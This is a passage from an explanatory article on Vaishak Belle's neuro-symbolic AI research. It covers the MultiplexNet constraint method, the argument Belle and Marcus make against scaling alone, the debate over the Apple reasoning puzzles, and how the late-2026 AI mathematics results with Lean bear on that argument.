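Other researchers have since proposed different definitions. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, requires that the action caused the outcome and that the person was aware of the action's possible moral consequences. Alfred's 0.375, by contrast, depends on the chances as he saw them, not on whether going back actually made him late. Belle's later paper, *Knowledge representation and acquisition for ethical AI*, calls the results on fairness and moral reasoning preliminary and describes tractable models as a good starting point.

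### Making a neural network obey a rule

The group has also worked on building rules into neural networks. Researchers often train a network to follow a rule by penalising it whenever its output breaks the rule. This makes violations rarer but doesn't prevent them, which could be dangerous if the rule is, say, a speed limit for a robot arm. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the network's output layer so that its output can't break the rule. Belle and his three co-authors presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2022.

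In their example, the output x must be either at least 2 or at most −2. The network first produces an unrestricted number z, and two formulas turn it into permitted values:

$$h_1=g(z)+2,\qquad h_2=-g(-z)-2$$

The function g is never negative, so h₁ is never below 2, h₂ is never above −2, and the output obeys the rule whichever branch the network uses. Hoernle and colleagues used g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) in their experiments, so z = 1 gives about 3.31 for h₁ and −2.31 for h₂. The network also learns a probability for each branch. During training, the program calculates the error for both branches, weights each error by its branch's probability and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

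The method works for any rule that can be written as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions such as "x + y is at least 5". Belle had used the same kinds of conditions in weighted model integration.

In one test, Hoernle and colleagues gave the network images of handwritten digits in groups of four. Each group formed a correct sum, such as 7 + 5 = 12, but the images had no labels identifying the digits. The network had only the rule that the first two digits add up to the number formed by the last two. It then identified 97.5% of new digits correctly. But the results depended heavily on the network's random starting values, and the figure covers only the five best runs, which the researchers picked without using labels.

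Another test used photographs from 100 classes in 20 broad groups. Maples and oaks, for instance, are both in the tree group. The rule required the network to assign nearly all the probability to one group, even if it split that probability among several classes within the group.

| Method | Exact class correct | Broad group correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
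| Network with a penalty | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Network designed for this task | 71.2% | 84.7% | 100% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4% | 85.4% | 100% |

MultiplexNet was slightly better than the others at choosing the group and slightly worse than the ordinary network at choosing the exact class. Its main advantage was that it always satisfied the rule without being specially designed for the task. But the rule didn't prevent it from choosing the wrong group for about 15% of the photographs, and made it highly confident in those wrong choices.

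Good rules can be hard to write. Hoernle and colleagues mention the rule that dogs have four legs. Nobody knows how to state it in terms of pixels, and it would be wrong for a photograph that cuts off the legs. A rule can also become too long. If 20 "this or that" conditions must all be true, writing them as a list of alternatives takes more than a million entries. In an emergency, the safest action might be one a rule forbids.

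The 2022 survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* placed MultiplexNet among the methods that guarantee their constraints are met. It also described NESTER, which passes a network's outputs to a separate program that enforces the rules, including soft rules that the system may sometimes break.

### Seminars

In February 2025, Belle and three colleagues also brought together researchers from outside his group for a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. According to *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), researchers on logic and on neural networks often work separately, and the organisers wanted to find techniques that the two fields share. The talks ranged from neural networks that process graphs to programs that write other programs.

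That November, Belle started a series of online talks on neuro-symbolic AI for the Turing Institute. The first speaker, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, compared learning from data with reasoning from models, and used model counting as an example of reasoning from models. Olga Fink followed with a talk on the assumptions engineers can build into learning systems.

The organisers of a later Dagstuhl seminar on neuro-symbolic AI wrote that most research in the field still uses synthetic problems for which researchers have a complete set of rules. MultiplexNet's handwritten sums are a problem of this kind.

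## Belle's public argument for combining neural networks with logic

Belle argues that making neural networks larger will not be enough to produce reliable AI, and that developers should combine them with symbolic reasoning. He made the case most fully with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the claim that "scaling is all you need", the idea that more data and bigger models will eventually lead to general-purpose AI.

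### The case against scaling alone

Belle and Marcus begin with why logic alone failed. Early AI researchers hoped to write down common sense in a formal language, but nobody could write down everything a program might need, and few statements hold without exception. Images and sound were harder still. A black-and-white image of only 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ different forms, far too many for anyone to write rules about. Neural networks handle images and sound very well, but Belle and Marcus think that networks without a symbolic component have six weaknesses of their own:

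- They struggle with reasoning that builds on several parts, and they can't reliably tell a cause from a correlation.
- They need large amounts of data, which many applications don't have.
- Experts can't easily add what they already know.
- People can't easily find out why a network gave a particular answer.
- A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may produce one that breaks a safety rule.
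- A network often does badly when conditions differ from those in its training data.

Symbolic methods help with some of these more than others. Suppose a hospital trains a network on adults' records to recommend doses of a drug. A short program can guarantee that no recommendation exceeds a fixed maximum by blocking every dose above it. If the hospital starts treating children, the network's recommendations may be poor, and the program will help only if someone has given it the right maximum for children.

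There is good evidence that symbolic methods can reduce the need for data. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, built a system in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether one object is behind another. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. Mao's system needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

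Belle and Marcus cite three studies of the failures of language models, the technology behind chatbots. A 2022 study found that the models were bad at planning, and two 2025 studies, by researchers at Salesforce and Apple, found that they struggled to carry out procedures precisely. Belle and Marcus conclude that current language models are probably not reliable for complex reasoning.

Belle and Marcus then argue that logical reasoning has to work whatever the names involved. If A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C, and the same holds if we call them X, Y and Z. A model that has mostly learned familiar examples might go wrong when the names change. They take this to suggest that a separate logical solver is "unavoidable". This is the weakest step in the argument, because the studies show that particular models failed, and a later network might succeed.

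They conclude, more cautiously, that neuro-symbolic AI is "likely necessary" for progress, mainly because reliable answers about objects require a world model, a description of what exists and how it behaves. But they don't think neuro-symbolic AI is sufficient.

### The Apple puzzles

The Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, using four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

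The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at around eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero on larger puzzles. They also wrote less working as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the full method and they only had to follow it. This is the study's best evidence for Belle and Marcus, since an ordinary program can follow the same method without mistakes.

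Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The researchers had counted cases with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three as failures, although these cases have no solution. Lawsen was right about this, but Claude had already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

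Lawsen also blamed the length of the answers. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, but eight disks would need only about 2,550. Lawsen accepted that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and argued that they chose to stop early. Small errors could also explain these failures. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time has only about an 8% chance of writing 2,550 tokens without an error, even if its method is correct.

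Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials and the program is a common textbook exercise. His solution resembles Belle's in that the model works out what to do and a conventional computer program carries it out exactly. The Apple study therefore shows that models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures by hand, but it is weak evidence about the limits of neural networks in general. Shojaee and colleagues described their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning.

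### What logic does not fix

Belle and Marcus concede that a network trained to follow a rule may still break it, or may follow it for the wrong reasons. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because it has to stop for both, it could learn to treat pedestrians as a kind of red light. It would then obey every rule in training, but if engineers reused it in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, it might drive into people.

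Another of their examples resembles the handwritten sums that Belle's group used to test MultiplexNet. Suppose a network is given three images of digits and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by labeling every image as zero, because 0 + 0 = 0. MultiplexNet would not rule out this answer, because the answer breaks no rule.

Belle and Marcus also concede that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify. They cite Belle's 2023 paper on ethical AI, which discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether offenders will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black offenders, mainly because its rates of false alarms and missed cases differed between black and white offenders. The program's maker objected to this way of measuring bias. Belle points out that many definitions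 of fairness are incompatible, so someone has to choose one before a program can enforce it. He adds that even collecting the data can reinforce existing privilege, and that research like his offers no insight into such problems.

Belle did not think that leaving critical decisions to people would be enough either. A harmful action may look harmless until its effects appear, and by then it may be too late for a person to intervene. He therefore wanted systems that can reason about their own choices and show which beliefs and observations led to them. He saw this as an extra safeguard within a wider system of human accountability.

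### Sutton and LeCun

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagrees with combining neural networks and logic. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI, and that systems relying on search, learning and more computing power had repeatedly outperformed theirs. In the 2025 Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, he said that adding a symbolic, more hand-made element is "probably a mistake".

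His objection is strong against projects such as Cyc, which has collected more than 25 million statements of common sense since 1984, such as "people love their children". Many of these have exceptions, and the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling called turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Belle and Marcus are more hopeful that ideas from Cyc could make language models trustworthy. But the objection is weaker against tools with a few general rules. The best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a search through the legal moves, and its programmers don't have to write down what good players think.

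Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that neuro-symbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. A common version of this worry is that training improves a network through many small adjustments, while a logical rule is either true or false and doesn't show which adjustment would help. Marra and colleagues call this a misconception. Developers can train the network on its own predictions about symbols while a separate program does the logic, and several methods work this way. However, these methods can be slow because the program may have to check a huge number of combinations.

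Most AI researchers seem to agree more with Belle than with Sutton. When the association that runs the AAAI conference surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority said that neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. But they answered before the results of late 2026, which are a much harder test of Belle and Marcus's argument.

### The mathematics of late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and made progress on 372, of which OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a flat surface so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours.

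About 45% of the papers included Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Mathematicians, and now AI models, rewrite proofs as code, and Lean verifies every step, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He produced the proof with Anthropic's Claude. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the proof is written in Lean, and mathematicians checked it with a program that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

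These results count heavily against Belle and Marcus's claim in the paper that language models' reasoning about mathematics is brittle and unreliable. Within months of the paper's publication, a model was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Lean can't fully explain this, because it only checks proofs that something else has found. About 400 of the October papers had no Lean code, and by mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn only three of them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all experts on Lean, wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

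Belle and Marcus's main examples of success are AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two Google DeepMind systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A year later, a general-purpose model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. General models had by then been catching up with specialised ones for some time.

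But Lean is a symbolic tool, so the same results can also support Belle and Marcus. Besides checking finished proofs, Lean can help a model learn, because a developer can reward the model whenever its proof passes. Marra and colleagues write that theorem provers and proof checkers already help train the leading models. It is unclear how much OpenAI used Lean in this way. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs and that the average result took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether Lean had only checked the proofs or had also helped find them. To settle this, someone would have to train two similar models, one with feedback from Lean and one without, and compare them.

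After the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the success might not carry over to other fields. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months and drawn on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar, and he is probably right that answers are harder to check there. But human guidance explains less about the October results, since nobody could have guided a model for months on each of 4,000 problems.

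Even in mathematics, a symbolic check has limits. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a statement, but a person must check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. A guarantee that a proof is correct also does not replace an explanation. The Riemann proof runs to 250,000 pages, and De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof should give people understanding.

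How far this supports Belle and Marcus depends on what counts as neuro-symbolic. In a footnote, they leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter, which runs ordinary code, counts in the same way as one with a SAT solver, which tests whether a logical formula can be true. If an interpreter is enough, the leading AI agents are already neuro-symbolic, and many people who believe in scaling could accept the paper's conclusion. If only logical tools count, the conclusion is much stronger, but the October papers without Lean code are hard to reconcile with it. The best-supported version of the argument is that symbolic tools are needed to be sure an answer is right. The stronger claim, that networks can't reason well without them, now looks doubtful.

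### Interviews and popular writing

In his popular work, Belle has been firmer than the paper about the limits of neural networks and has taken a broader view of what could remedy them. In Future Medicine's *Deep Learning Is Reaching Its Limits. Here's What's Coming* (2025), he said that a model used in drug discovery is only "putting together pieces that it has seen" and can't come up with things nobody has thought of. He said that chatbots that seem to think are still relying on retrieval. He compared them with a person whose headphones stop working for the first time. The person has no memory of the problem, but knows that the headphones connect to the phone by Bluetooth, so they check those settings first.

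He gave that interview in November 2025. His claim about originality has not held up well, at least for mathematics, but his other main point, that users "won't necessarily know" when a model is right, has held up better. He also said that neuro-symbolic AI may not be the only solution, because it still relies on a neural network.

In the second of his Bayes Centre articles, from March 2026, Belle wrote that being able to run Python code changes a language model in an important way, because it can calculate and check instead of guessing. This suggests that he would count using a code interpreter as combining neural networks with logic, a case he and Marcus had left open. He noted that AlphaProof works in a field with clear rules and that less formal problems are harder. He thought it plausible that language models would take over routine writing while their abilities levelled off, without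 reaching "genuine reasoning or creativity". The mathematics of autumn 2026 makes this forecast look too low.

By August 2026 Belle was using coding assistants as his main example. *Why Scaling Won't Fix What's Actually Wrong With AI* (2026), a summary by the training company Cambridge Spark of its podcast interview with him, says that Claude Code is already neuro-symbolic because the model interprets a request and passes the exact calculation to another program. Belle argued that this is why AI-written code has improved so much more than AI-written prose. A computer can detect the error caused by a missing semicolon, whereas an awkward sentence may not be wrong at all.

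He also described a model that advised someone to walk to a car wash because it was close by, even though they needed to bring the car. He calls such mistakes confabulation, since the model produces something plausible without being aware that it is wrong.

In the interview, Belle also discussed the subject of his doctoral research, what one agent knows about another. Suppose Ann leaves her keys in a drawer and Bob moves them while she is out. She will look in the drawer, even though we know the keys aren't there. Belle said that this kind of reasoning becomes difficult for language models as conversations become more complex. His team uses the model to translate the situation into a formal description, then passes that to a solver, which works out who believes what.

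Belle seems to have said little in public about catastrophic risks from AI or about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He and Marcus end their paper by hoping for "more alignable" systems, but they don't explain how logic would achieve this. In the Bayes Centre article, he called for "serious conversations" about regulation without proposing a specific rule, and he wanted developers to weigh the benefits of AI against its environmental harm.

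Belle recommends generative AI for tasks where high reliability isn't critical, a person can oversee the results, and recombining existing patterns is enough. He has also warned that junior engineers who rely on AI tools may never learn the skills that senior engineers bring to those tools.
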